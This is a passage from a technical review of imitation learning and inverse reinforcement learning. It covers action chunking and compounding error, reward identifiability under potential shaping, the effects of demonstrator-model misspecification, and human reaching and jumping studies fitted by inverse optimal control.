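Suppose a copy in system B has learned expert A's policy and plans as if it were in system A. If it replans at every step, x grows by a factor of 2.3 each time. If it starts from y = 0 and plans a whole chunk, its first action is just as wrong, but the plan assumes that this action reaches the target, so it includes no further action. System B then shrinks the error by itself. A chunk of ten steps would be slightly too short to bring x below its original size, but after 11 steps x is 92% of that size, and after 20 steps it is 35%.

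In a simulated task where a robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it, Zhang and colleagues found that carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased the success rate. Planning a chunk but carrying out only its first action helped much less. The robot had a low-level controller that moved its hand to commanded positions, which they argue makes the dynamics stable. In a simulated running task without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

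Later measurements cast doubt on stability as the main explanation. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, disturbed single actions in 12 simulated manipulation tasks, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and measured how the deviation changed over 24 steps. In each task, the deviation shrank by at least half in at most 5.5% of the recorded states, and at least doubled in 3% to 31%, depending on the task. It also seldom shrank when the policy replanned at every step.

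These results don't refute the theorem's assumption. If a deviation shrank by 2% per step, 62% would remain after 24 steps, and Goyal would not count the state as stable. But the theorem would then require very long chunks, because their length must be proportional to 1/log(1/ρ), which is about 50 when ρ = 0.98. Several of the policies Goyal tested plan only eight actions. On the tool-hanging task, where Zhang and colleagues saw a large benefit, only 1.4% of the demonstrated states were clearly stable and 31% were clearly unstable.

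Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, offer another explanation. They tested *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on what the robot observed several steps earlier. Less error had built up by then, so the robot was more likely to be in a situation the expert had demonstrated. For smooth, deterministic dynamics, they prove the same limit on compounding error for delays as for chunks. Over H steps, with a delay or chunk of k steps, the error grows by a factor of order (k + 1)^(H/k), compared with 2ᴴ in the worst case for a policy that uses only the current state. For 100 steps and k = 10, this is about 10¹⁰ instead of 10³⁰.

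On a set of 90 simulated household tasks, policies that chose one action at a time succeeded in 69% of attempts, chunking policies in 89% and delayed policies in 94%. On the tool-hanging task, the figures were 28%, 75% and 52%, so a fixed delay doesn't explain all of chunking's benefit there. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that a chunking policy also works like an average of several models, because it learns to predict each action from several earlier moments. The same policy with a delay chosen at random at each step succeeded in 72% of attempts.

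Compounding error is only one reason copies fail. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested copies of an expert who responds only to the current state, so replanning at every step should work best. With 100 demonstrations, the copy did better when it carried out four actions before replanning, which suggests compounding error. With more data, this effect faded, and it mattered more whether the expert's actions also depended on the past.

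### When the dynamics are unstable

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for dynamics that are unstable without the expert. Even if the copy is allowed to be non-smooth and random and to remember everything it has seen, its execution error on some task is at least a constant times the smaller of 2ᴴεₙ and 1. So no method that learns only by watching the expert can avoid compounding error in general.

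The proof requires at least 8 ln(2H) state variables for a horizon of H steps, or 43 when H is 100. With a single state variable, alternating between two corrections can still work. The theorem therefore leaves open whether someone could safely copy the movements of an arm with four state variables.

Since no algorithm can solve the problem in general, the data have to change. In a method called DAgger, the copy runs, the expert says what they would have done in the states it reached, and the copy learns from the answers. Zhang and colleagues show that a single round of data collection can be enough. They add random noise to the expert's actions during the task but record the actions the expert intended. They then train the copy on an equal mixture of demonstrations with and without noise.

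The copy's squared execution error is at most a constant times the horizon times its squared training error, provided that the dynamics and both policies are smooth, the expert's closed loop is incrementally stable, and the noise is not too large. The noise works because it pushes the state mainly in the directions that the copy's own errors would. In the simulated running task where chunking failed, this method performed about as well as DAgger.

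An experimenter could similarly nudge people's arms as they reach. But someone who has only a recording of undisturbed behaviour, such as the GPS traces of the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, can't add disturbances afterwards.

### What changes when the dynamics are known

All of these lower bounds assume that the learner doesn't know the dynamics. A learner that knows the hand moves like system A can reject every policy whose a is outside the range −2.4 to −0.4, even if every demonstration has x = 0. Simchowitz and colleagues note that if the dynamics are known and the expert is known to be stable, searching only among policies that are stable under those dynamics avoids the problem, though the search may be slow. The CLF method assumes known dynamics and searches this way, so its stability proofs don't conflict with the lower bounds.

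The two kinds of guarantee are not quite the same, though. A Lyapunov function only has to fall, so it can certify a policy that approaches the target more and more slowly. Tu and colleagues study closed loops of the form

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηxₜ|xₜ|ᵖ/(1 + |xₜ|ᵖ) + ηuₜ

where u is a disturbance, η is a small positive number and a larger p makes the pull towards the target weaker near it. With p = 1, a constant disturbance of 0.01 holds the state about 0.1 from the target. The system is behaviourally stable, but it magnifies small errors tenfold.

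Tu and colleagues also work out how many demonstrations a learner needs if it knows the dynamics and considers only policies whose closed loops are as incrementally stable as the expert's. If disturbances fade exponentially, the number is proportional to 1/ε² for an error of ε, whatever the horizon T. For the system above with p = 1, their bound grows like T³/ε⁴. Earlier researchers had found that stability constraints made learning more efficient in experiments, but had not derived such bounds.

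They tested the same methods with and without a stability term, which the handwriting tests of the CLF method did not do. In a simulated system with ten state variables, they cloned an expert from 250 demonstrations of 100 steps. With p = 1, the copy typically ended 0.34 from the expert's final state without the stability term and 0.15 from it with the term. With p = 5, the distances were 2.07 and 1.90, but this difference was within the variation between runs. The stability term was a penalty that training didn't have to reduce to zero, so it didn't guarantee stability, but it didn't make the final state less accurate.

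In a separate test on a linear system, the stability constraint made only a small difference, and only when the expert was nearly unstable and there were few demonstrations. Tu and colleagues therefore left it out when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk.

As in the tests of the CLF method, stability alone doesn't determine how the copy behaves in states the demonstrations never reach. In system A, a policy with a = −0.5 passes the check, but it takes dozens of steps to do what the expert does in one.

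## How close to the assumed model must the demonstrator be for the inferred objective to be right?

An observer who knows the dynamics, has unlimited data and models the demonstrator exactly may still be unable to tell what the person wants, because different objectives can produce identical behaviour. For example, the cost functions 3x² + u² and 135x⁴ + u⁴ lead to the same reach for a cup. If the person departs from the model, this can introduce a second error in the inferred objective, and researchers disagree about how large that error can be.

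### Many objectives, one behaviour

Suppose a person is either indoors or in the garden and decides every minute whether to stay or move to the other place. They discount future rewards by a factor of γ = 0.9 per minute. One possible reward function gives 1 for each minute they stay in the garden and 0 for everything else. Staying in the garden forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and going out from indoors and then staying there is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

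*Positive scaling* multiplies the reward by a positive number. Someone who gets a reward of 5 a minute in the garden ranks all policies in the same order as someone who gets 1.

*Potential shaping* adds the kind of term that AIRL has to learn separately, γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ can be any function of the state. Let Φ be 10 in the garden and 0 indoors. Walking out then pays 9, staying out pays 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and walking back in costs 10. This person gets nothing from being in the garden, but likes going out and hates coming back in. Walking out and staying out is still worth 9, because most of the added terms cancel:

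[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every policy's total changes by the same amount, which depends only on the starting state s₀.

*Redistribution over next states* is possible when an action has an uncertain outcome. Suppose the garden door sticks half the time. Adding 6 to the reward when the door opens and subtracting 6 when it sticks leaves the average reward unchanged, so it doesn't affect whether the person tries the door.

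For fixed dynamics and a fixed discount factor, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. Skalse and Abate build on this result and on a similar one, that only potential shaping and redistribution leave a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour the same. Since neither of those changes affects the ranking, an observer who correctly assumes Boltzmann rationality can learn how the person ranks all policies.

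Perfect behaviour reveals less about the reward than behaviour with mistakes. Suppose the reward for staying indoors is −5 a minute instead of 0. The best policy is still to walk out and stay out, so a perfectly rational person behaves as before. But walking in and out every minute, which used to be as good as staying indoors, is now much better. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would reveal this difference through their mistakes. When indoors, they would stay there 29% of the time under the original reward and 0.3% of the time under the new one.

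### Guarantees that don't need a unique answer

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for apprenticeship learning avoids the problem because it holds for every possible set of weights at once. If a machine walks out to the garden, stays there and walks back in as often as the person does, with the same timing, it earns the same reward whether the person likes being in the garden or likes going out to it, so nobody has to find out which is true.

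*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for demonstrators who make Boltzmann-rational mistakes. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine's policy earns at most ε less than the best possible policy. The observer starts with a prior distribution over rewards and updates it after each demonstration. The method picks the starting state from which another demonstration should reveal most about the mistakes in the machine's current policy. It doesn't try to pin down the reward itself, because some details of the reward don't affect which policy is best. For example, once it is clear that walking out is better than staying in, learning how much better wouldn't improve the policy.

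Bajgar and colleagues prove that the expected number of demonstrations is at most

4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and h, which measures the initial uncertainty, is at most 1.1|S||A|(|A| − 1). For the two-state garden with β = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, the bound is about 310,000 demonstrations. In simulations, the method needed far fewer. On a 10 × 10 grid with random rewards, a variant of it reached ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 steps, each of which recorded a single choice.

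The observer calculates the probability in this guarantee from the prior and the demonstrator model. That probability is only as reliable as the assumptions that the person is Boltzmann-rational and that the observer knows β and the dynamics.

### When the estimate converges to the truth

An observer who wants the objective itself can hope for *consistency*, which means that the estimate converges to the truth as the data grow without limit. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, prove a version of this for systems with random disturbances. The observer knows the dynamics and the discount factor, and the cost is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. For a candidate cost l and a candidate value function V, let

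ψ(x, u) = l(x, u) + γE[V(next state)] − V(x)

where E stands for the average over the disturbances. If V really is the value function of l, then ψ is the extra cost of taking action u instead of the best action, like the (u + 3x)² of the reaching hand. It is never negative, and it is zero for every action of an optimal person.

The method chooses l and V to minimize the average of ψ over the recorded states and actions, while keeping ψ nonnegative everywhere. It also requires the integral of ψ over all possible states and actions to be at least 1. Without this, a constant cost would always fit perfectly, since every action is optimal for it. As in the CLF method, using polynomials and sums of squares makes the search a convex program.

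Wang and colleagues prove that the average of ψ over the person's behaviour tends to zero as the polynomials' degrees and the number of demonstrations grow. In the limit, the person's policy is optimal for the inferred cost. But the inferred cost converges to the true one only if no other weighted sum of the features explains the behaviour, apart from rescalings of the true cost. They point out that this condition can fail, since doing nothing is optimal for both u² and u⁴.

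The 2025 proof also assumes that the recordings are exact. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) allows for measurement errors with a known distribution. Such errors bias the averages that the method uses. For example, if a camera's position error has mean zero and variance 0.01, the average squared position is too large by 0.01. The observer can remove this bias because the error distribution is known.

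They tested the method in 100 simulated trials on a linear system whose states and actions ranged from −1 to 1. Each trial had 256 short demonstrations with measurement errors of about 0.05. After scaling the true and estimated weights to length 1, the errors in the two weights on the state had standard deviations of about 0.007 and 0.012. An observer can therefore cope with noisy recordings, but both papers assume that the person's actual behaviour is optimal.

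### Measuring how wrong a reward is

To study what happens when the demonstrator model is wrong, Skalse and Abate first need a distance between rewards that reflects how they rank policies. The length of the difference between two rewards doesn't reflect this. Multiplying a reward by a thousand can move it far by that measure without changing how it ranks any policies. A tiny reward for staying in the garden is also close to an equally tiny penalty for staying there, although they rank all policies in opposite orders.

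To measure the distance between two rewards, they first remove the irrelevant differences. They replace each reward with the one that has the smallest sum of squares among all rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and redistribution. They then scale each result to length 1, unless it is zero. The distance is half the length of the difference between the two results. It is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that ranks all policies equally is at a distance of 0.5 from every reward that doesn't.

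This distance limits the harm that a wrong reward can do. If a machine switches to a policy that scores at least as high as the old one under the inferred reward, its loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. A matching lower bound shows that when the distance is large, some switch that looks harmless under the inferred reward loses a large share of that gap.

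### Small changes in behaviour

A demonstrator model is continuous if a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy. Boltzmann rationality is an example. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model is robust to small changes in behaviour. However small a change we allow, there are two rewards that rank policies in almost opposite orders, even though the demonstrator's policies under them differ by less than that amount.

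People who hardly care about anything are the simplest example. Suppose one person gets a reward of 0.001 for each minute in the garden and another loses 0.001. With β = 1, the first chooses to stay about 50.05% of the time and the second about 49.98%. An observer would have to watch the choice well over a million times to tell them apart.

Excluding tiny rewards doesn't solve the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward look large without affecting behaviour. For example, an agent that gets 9 for going out, −10 for coming back and −1 for each minute outside is indifferent between all policies. Adding or subtracting 0.001 for each minute outside gives two large rewards that are almost impossible to distinguish but rank the policies in opposite orders.

 

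If a machine got the first person's wishes exactly backwards, that person would lose at most 0.01 in total reward. The distance doesn't reflect how small this loss is, because it scales every reward to the same length. The theorem no longer applies if the observer knows that the person's reward, with shaping and redistribution removed, is at least a certain size and no larger than some upper limit. Under Boltzmann rationality, a small enough change in behaviour would then cause only a small error in the inferred reward, because any two rewards in that range that rank the policies differently produce different behaviour.

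### Small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics

Skalse and Abate also consider models with the right form but the wrong parameters. If the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred objective can't be guaranteed to be closer than a distance of 0.5 to the true one. An observer who ignored the demonstrations and reported complete indifference could make the same guarantee. The result covers exact optimality, Boltzmann rationality and any other model whose behaviour doesn't change under potential shaping.

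To see why, suppose two people discount future reward by a factor of 0.9 per minute, while the observer assumes 0.89. The first person gets 1 for each minute of staying in the garden. The second gets −90 for walking from the house to the garden, 11 for each minute of staying there and 100 for walking back. The second reward is the first after potential shaping, with Φ = −100 in the garden and 0 in the house. Walking out to the garden and staying there is worth 9 to both people, and they behave identically.

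The observer must therefore infer the same reward for both people. But with the assumed factor of 0.89, walking out and staying out is worth about 8.1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, while staying indoors is worth 0 under both. The inferred reward must be wrong about at least one person. With larger payments of this kind, two rewards that produce the same behaviour can rank the policies in almost opposite orders. The distance between them is then close to 1, so any inferred reward is at least about 0.5 from one of them. Even if the assumed discount factor is closer to the true one, large enough payments create the same problem.

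Errors in the dynamics have a similar effect through redistribution. Suppose the observer thinks the garden door opens 50% of the time, but it actually opens 51% of the time. Adding X to the reward when the door opens and subtracting X when it sticks has an average effect of zero in the observer's model, but actually adds an average of 0.02X per attempt. That is 0.12 if X is 6, but 120 if X is 6,000, which is far more than anything else in the reward.

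Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for any move to the right, while another gives −1 for a straight move to the right and 2 for a diagonal one. If both give the same values with opposite signs for moves to the left, they are identical on average on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every move is straight, the first reward is higher for going right and the second is higher for going left.

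An error in the Boltzmann temperature, by contrast, does no harm by this measure, because behaviour depends only on β times the reward. An observer who assumes β = 1 for a person with β = 5 infers a reward that is five times too large but ranks all policies correctly. The reward's scale would matter only for a purpose such as weighing one person's reward against another's.

### A more hopeful result

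Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a better model of the person leads to a better estimate of the reward. They describe the reward by parameters θ, and the observer picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under the assumed model.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures the model's error as the average of log(p/p̂) over the person's actions, where p is the true probability of an action and p̂ is the model's. If someone goes out 80% of the time and the model predicts 70%, the divergence is about 0.026.

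Their first result is as bad as those of Skalse and Abate. For any set of recorded continuous actions and any model, they construct a demonstrator whose KL divergence from the model is arbitrarily small in every state, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half its maximum.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether they prefer low or high numbers. The person prefers low numbers but has an extreme liking for a tiny interval around 1, which the observer's model leaves out. The model is still almost right, because the interval is so narrow that the person hardly ever picks a number from it. But the observer sees only one choice, which happens to be 1, and infers a preference for high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, since the person's oddities would have to coincide with exactly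 the actions in the data.

Their second result requires *strong log-concavity*. As θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards at a rate of at least some positive number c. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in θ is then at most

(2/c) × the average KL divergence

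where the average is over the states that the person visits. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.026, the error in θ is typically at most about 0.32. For small differences, the KL divergence grows with the square of the difference in probabilities, so halving the difference between the model and the person roughly halves the bound on the error.

Log-concavity can fail in simple situations. Hong and colleagues give a 3 × 3 grid on which going up is the best action if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also require the condition to hold in every state, though their proof only needs it to hold on average over the recorded data. Requiring it everywhere excludes any state in which the person's choice reveals nothing about θ, such as a trap where all actions are equally useless.

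They also bound the KL divergence for particular errors. For a wrong discount factor, it is at most

2|A|R |γ̂ − γ| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ))

where γ̂ is the assumed factor and R is the largest possible reward for one step. The bound shrinks to zero with the error, but it can be very loose. With two actions, R = 1 and factors of 0.89 and 0.9, it is about 3.6. A model could have a divergence that large if it gave a probability of less than 3% to something the person always does.

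### Tests on grids, a lander and people

Hong and colleagues tested whether the inferred reward gets worse as the assumed model of the demonstrator does. On three small grids, an agent could settle for a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time, but some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, a small divergence from the assumed model led to a small error in the inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally to the divergence.

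The second set of tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning the game. The results were similar.

For the last test, ten people played the game. They tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained one policy to imitate all ten and treated it as the true demonstrator. They then gave the observer a series of models, from a nearly optimal player to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the better the observer inferred where the pad was.

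This is encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one number. The improved models were also blends that included the correct model, which a researcher studying a new person doesn't have.

### Why the two papers disagree

The two papers make different assumptions about which rewards are possible. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, the only unknown was the value of a goal or the position of a pad. Changing a single number of this kind cannot add potential shaping to the reward. Skalse and Abate allow any reward for any combination of state, action and next state, including a penalty of 90 for walking into the garden.

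Strong log-concavity rules out such ambiguity. If two different values of θ led to the same behaviour, every action would have to be more probable at the midpoint between them than at either value. This is impossible, because the action probabilities add up to 1 for every θ. The condition therefore excludes the pairs of rewards that Skalse and Abate use in their proofs about the discount factor and the dynamics.

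Limiting the size of the rewards that potential shaping can add also makes it much less damaging. If no reward for entering or leaving the garden could exceed 10, then with an assumed discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9, walking out and staying out would still be worth at least about 7.2 instead of 9, so staying indoors would never look better.

The papers also measure different things. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee to cover every reward the person might have, so a single bad pair defeats it. Hong and colleagues bound the average error over data sets for one true reward, measuring error as the distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate criticise this measure because rewards that are a small distance apart can rank policies in opposite orders. They also object that the true reward is rarely the only one that fits the data, and that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds.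 Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

The two results are compatible. An observer with a short list of features and good reason to believe it is complete is closer to the situation that Hong and colleagues studied, while an observer who fits a neural network to rewards for individual transitions is closer to the situation that Skalse and Abate studied. Shortening the list makes the inference more stable but raises the chance that the true reward isn't among the candidates.

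### A wrong objective can still predict stable behaviour

The reaching hand has a single unknown, q. The observer sees the policy u = −3x, assumes the dynamics dx/dt = ax + u, and looks for a cost of the form qx² + u². The equation k² − 2ak − q = 0 then gives

q = 9 − 6a

If a is 1, q is 3. An observer who takes a to be 1.2 infers q = 1.8, so a 20% error in a lowers the inferred q by 40%. An observer who takes a to be 1.5 infers q = 0, as if the person didn't mind being far from the cup, and above 1.5 no meaningful cost of this form fits. But a 1% error in a changes the inferred q by only 2%. Small errors in a cause only small errors in q here because the observer considers only one family of costs.

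An observer who records the hand's movement as well as the person's actions can easily detect the mistake. The hand moves as dx/dt = −2x, but an observer who assumes a = 1.2 expects dx/dt = −1.8x. A mistake is harder to detect when the person is wrong about the dynamics. Someone with q = 1.8 who believes that a = 1.2 also uses u = −3x. The observer, who has correctly measured a = 1, infers q = 3, and the hand moves exactly as the observer predicts.

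Unnoticed discounting has a similar effect. If the person weights the cost at time t by e^(−ρt), the policy changes as if a were reduced by ρ/2. Someone who uses u = −3x with ρ = 1 has q = 6, but an observer who assumes no discounting infers q = 3.

Now suppose the observer uses the inferred cost to predict behaviour on a new system with a = 2. The optimal policy has k = 2 + √(4 + q), and the closed loop is dx/dt = −√(4 + q) x. For a hand that starts 10 cm from the cup, the predictions are:

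| Value of a assumed at first | Inferred q | Predicted k when a = 2 | Predicted distance after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.65 | 0.7 cm |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.41 | 0.9 cm |
| 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 1.4 cm |

All three objectives predict that the hand will reach the cup. For q = 0, when the cost depends only on effort, this prediction depends on the observer considering only policies that reach the cup. For every positive q, the prediction is stable without this restriction.

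A stability guarantee can therefore hold even when the inferred objective is badly wrong, so correctly predicting that the hand will arrive is very weak evidence that the objective is right. The error would matter if a robot could save the person effort by slowing the reach. A person with q = 0 wouldn't mind the delay at all, while a person with q = 3 might mind it a great deal.

### Learning the goals and the mistakes together

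An observer who doesn't trust any demonstrator model could try to learn one from the data along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring the simplest combination of reward and model is not enough to separate a person's goals from their irrationality. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that there are always degenerate solutions that fit the behaviour without solving the problem.

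At least three explanations fit every recording of someone who walks into the garden and stays there. They may like the garden and do what is best for them, hate it and always do what is worst for them, or not care where they are and go out from habit. The second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first, since it only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the rule for choosing actions. The third needs no reward at all. Most people would dismiss the second at once, but they would be relying on what they already know about people, which isn't in the recording.

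More demonstrations of the same kind don't provide this knowledge. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

A person's mistakes can even help an observer who knows how that person tends to go wrong. Hong and colleagues report that Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, found that an observer who knows the type of irrationality can sometimes infer the reward better from an irrational demonstrator than from an optimal one.

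Suppose a person can stop at a waypoint worth 1 or walk three more steps to a goal worth somewhere between 1 and 4. An optimal person with a discount factor of 0.98 per step walks on whenever the goal is worth more than 1.06, so seeing them walk on reveals almost nothing about its value. A short-sighted person with a discount factor of 0.7 walks on only if the goal is worth more than about 2.9. If the observer knows the person is short-sighted, either choice rules out a large part of the range. If the observer assumes the person is optimal and sees them stop, they will conclude that the goal is worth less than 1.06, when it could be worth as much as 2.9.

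## Do people behave as these methods assume?

To guarantee that predicted behaviour settles at its goal, an observer must assume that the person has a single target, reaches it, keeps the same objective throughout and acts almost optimally apart from random noise. The best evidence for near-optimal action comes from studies of arm movements, which last less than a second and which people have practised all their lives.

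### Reaching for a bar

When people reach for a point, their hands follow an almost straight path, speeding up and then slowing down. Very different cost functions predict this equally well, including those that penalize jerky hand motion and those that penalize rapid changes in joint torque. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, therefore asked 20 people to touch a tall vertical bar anywhere they liked, a task for which these cost functions predict clearly different movements. Seated participants looked at the bar, closed their eyes and quickly touched it with a fingertip, 20 times from each of five starting postures.

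The eight candidate costs came from earlier research. Three penalised jerky or abrupt motion of the hand or joints, and the others included torque, mechanical energy and the activity of the nerves that drive the muscles. For each person, a computer tried many weighted sums of the costs. It solved the forward problem for each sum from all five postures and compared the results with the person's average paths.

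For 15 of the 20 people, the best sum consisted mostly of mechanical energy and smoothness at the joints. Averaged over all participants, energy made up about 40% of the total cost and joint smoothness about 35%. Each person's mean error was between 1.7 and 6.5 cm, for movements typically 30 to 70 cm long.

Berret and colleagues then applied the same mix of costs to everyone and compared its predictions with those of the single costs. The mix's prediction of where people touched the bar was off by about 8 cm on average, compared with about 5 cm for joint smoothness alone, 11 cm for energy alone and 23 cm for nerve activity alone. But only the mix predicted the curve of the paths correctly. From two of the postures, joint smoothness alone predicted paths that curved the wrong way, and energy alone predicted paths that curved too much. The best cost therefore depends partly on which feature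 of the movement the observer wants to predict.

Combining costs helped less in another arm study. *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* reports a path error of 5.5 cm for a mixed cost and 6.2 cm for a kinematic cost, which depends only on how the arm moves. The difference was not statistically significant. A cost on energy alone had the largest error, 15.5 cm.

### Optimal on average

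These models describe average movements. Maroger (2021) found the same for walking, where people varied a great deal but an optimal control model closely approximated the average path.

Two participants in the bar experiment behaved unusually. One touched points all over the bar, and the other became much more variable halfway through. The fitted costs for these two contained no energy term, and their errors were 6.1 and 6.2 cm. Choosing a new place to touch each time wastes energy, so Berret and colleagues suggest these people had other motivations. The most predictable participants also varied from trial to trial, usually within a region of the bar where the cost was close to its minimum. Berret and colleagues suggest people may aim to keep the cost below some threshold instead of minimising it. If so, all movements below the threshold would be equally acceptable, whereas Boltzmann rationality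 makes lower-cost movements more likely.

The experiment supports the assumption that people act near-optimally, but it doesn't test convergence. The model required the hand to be at rest on the bar at the end of the recorded time, so it could not have predicted a miss. Participants repeated the movement when they clearly missed the bar, which happened in fewer than 5% of trials. Nobody pushed the participants' arms to see whether they would still reach the bar, and participants couldn't correct the movement by sight because their eyes were closed.

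### How noise changes the weights

Solving the forward problem again for every set of weights can take several days, according to *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A faster method, *inverse KKT*, uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) optimality conditions. If a movement is optimal, a tiny permissible change to it doesn't change the total cost to first order. The observer puts the recorded movement into this condition and uses a single least-squares calculation to find the weights that come closest to satisfying it.

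The shortcut works if the recording is exactly optimal, but noise biases it. Suppose someone reaches towards a shelf 2 units away but dislikes stretching, so they choose the distance x that minimises

(2 − x)² + wx²

If w = 1, the best distance is 1. Suppose their actual reaches vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. An observer who solves the forward problem looks for the w whose predicted distance, 2/(1 + w), best matches the recordings. With enough recordings, this gives w = 1. Inverse KKT instead tries to bring (1 + w)x − 2, which is half the slope of the cost, as close to zero as possible. Least squares then gives

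1 + w = 2 × (mean of x)/(mean of x²) = 2/1.25

so w = 0.6. More recordings don't remove the error, because the variation in x raises the mean of x² however many there are.

Movement data make this worse because smoothness costs depend on accelerations or jerks, which the observer has to calculate from positions. Suppose a camera records 200 positions a second, each with an independent error of 1 mm. An acceleration calculated from three successive positions then has a typical error of about 98 m/s², ten times the acceleration due to gravity. Filtering removes much of this error, but it can also remove real features of the movement.

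Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, advise against using inverse KKT in its current form. They cite *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control*, a simulation study in which 0.1° errors in the joint angles caused large errors in both the weights and the predicted trajectory.

Their own method searches for the weights and the optimal movement at the same time. They tested it on a simulated arm with two joints and five candidate costs, adding 0.1° to 10° of noise to a single movement. It found essentially the same solutions as repeatedly solving the forward problem, and was 15 times faster. At some noise levels, though, it reproduced the true trajectory well with the wrong weights. Bečanović and colleagues explain that some costs, such as those on joint velocity and joint jerk, are correlated, so trading one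 for the other barely changes the movement. A better algorithm can therefore remove the bias of inverse KKT without making the weights identifiable.

### Telling a good fit from the true cost

Researchers can compare the inferred cost function with the true one only if they chose the true one themselves. *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (2021) makes this comparison with a simulated five-segment walker, testing the effects of sensor noise, errors in the body model and uncertainty about which terms belong in the cost function. Researchers studying real people need other checks.

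One test is whether any mix of the candidates could explain the movement. *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (Bečanović, Miller and colleagues, 2022) measures the distance from the recorded movement to the nearest movement that is optimal for some mix. If the distance is large, the list of candidates is wrong. For example, a person who moves their hand with u = −1.5x is some distance from every policy that a cost of the form qx² + u² can produce.

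The distance is hard to compute because an ordinary search may miss the best mix, so it gives only an upper bound. To rule out a list of candidates, the observer needs a proof that no mix comes closer. The 2022 paper gives a way to find such a proof for quadratic costs with linear constraints, but the torques of a real arm depend on its joint angles in a more complicated way. A small distance shows only that the list contains one adequate explanation, and it may contain several.

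Predicting movements under new conditions is a stronger check. For example, adding a weight to the hand could distinguish the cost functions 3x² + u² and 135x⁴ + u⁴, which explain the same reach. Berret and colleagues fitted each person's cost weights to all five starting postures at once, so their errors of 1.7 to 6.5 cm measure how well the model fits those postures. Errors in a new posture could be larger.

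### Objectives that change during a movement

Someone jumping to a target has to take off at the right speed, bring their feet forward and absorb the landing. In *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives*, Westermann, Lin and Kulić (2020) allowed the weights to change during the jump. Twenty-two people each made 36 standing jumps to targets at 55%, 70% or 85% of their maximum distance. The researchers moved a 0.2-second window along each recording and estimated the weights of 17 costs in each window.

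The average pattern was similar at all three distances. During take-off, the largest weights were on the height of the body's centre of mass and its forward speed relative to the toes. In flight, the main weight was on the forward speed of the toes, and after landing it was again on the height of the centre of mass.

These weights may not reflect the jumpers' priorities, for several reasons. Westermann and colleagues had to put the 17 costs on a common scale, and when they set this scale using the whole jump, the take-off or the landing instead of the flight, a single cost typically dominated. Jumpers can't change the path of their centre of mass during flight, so that part of the recording can't show how much they care about it. Westermann and colleagues also used inverse KKT, and Bečanović and colleagues say that researchers who use this method rarely put the recovered weights back into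 the forward problem to check whether they reproduce the movement.

Changing weights also don't imply a changing objective. Suppose the hand moves as dx/dt = u and the person minimises the integral of u² plus 10 times the squared distance from the cup at a fixed finishing time. Solving the forward problem gives u = −kx with

k = 1/(0.1 + time left)

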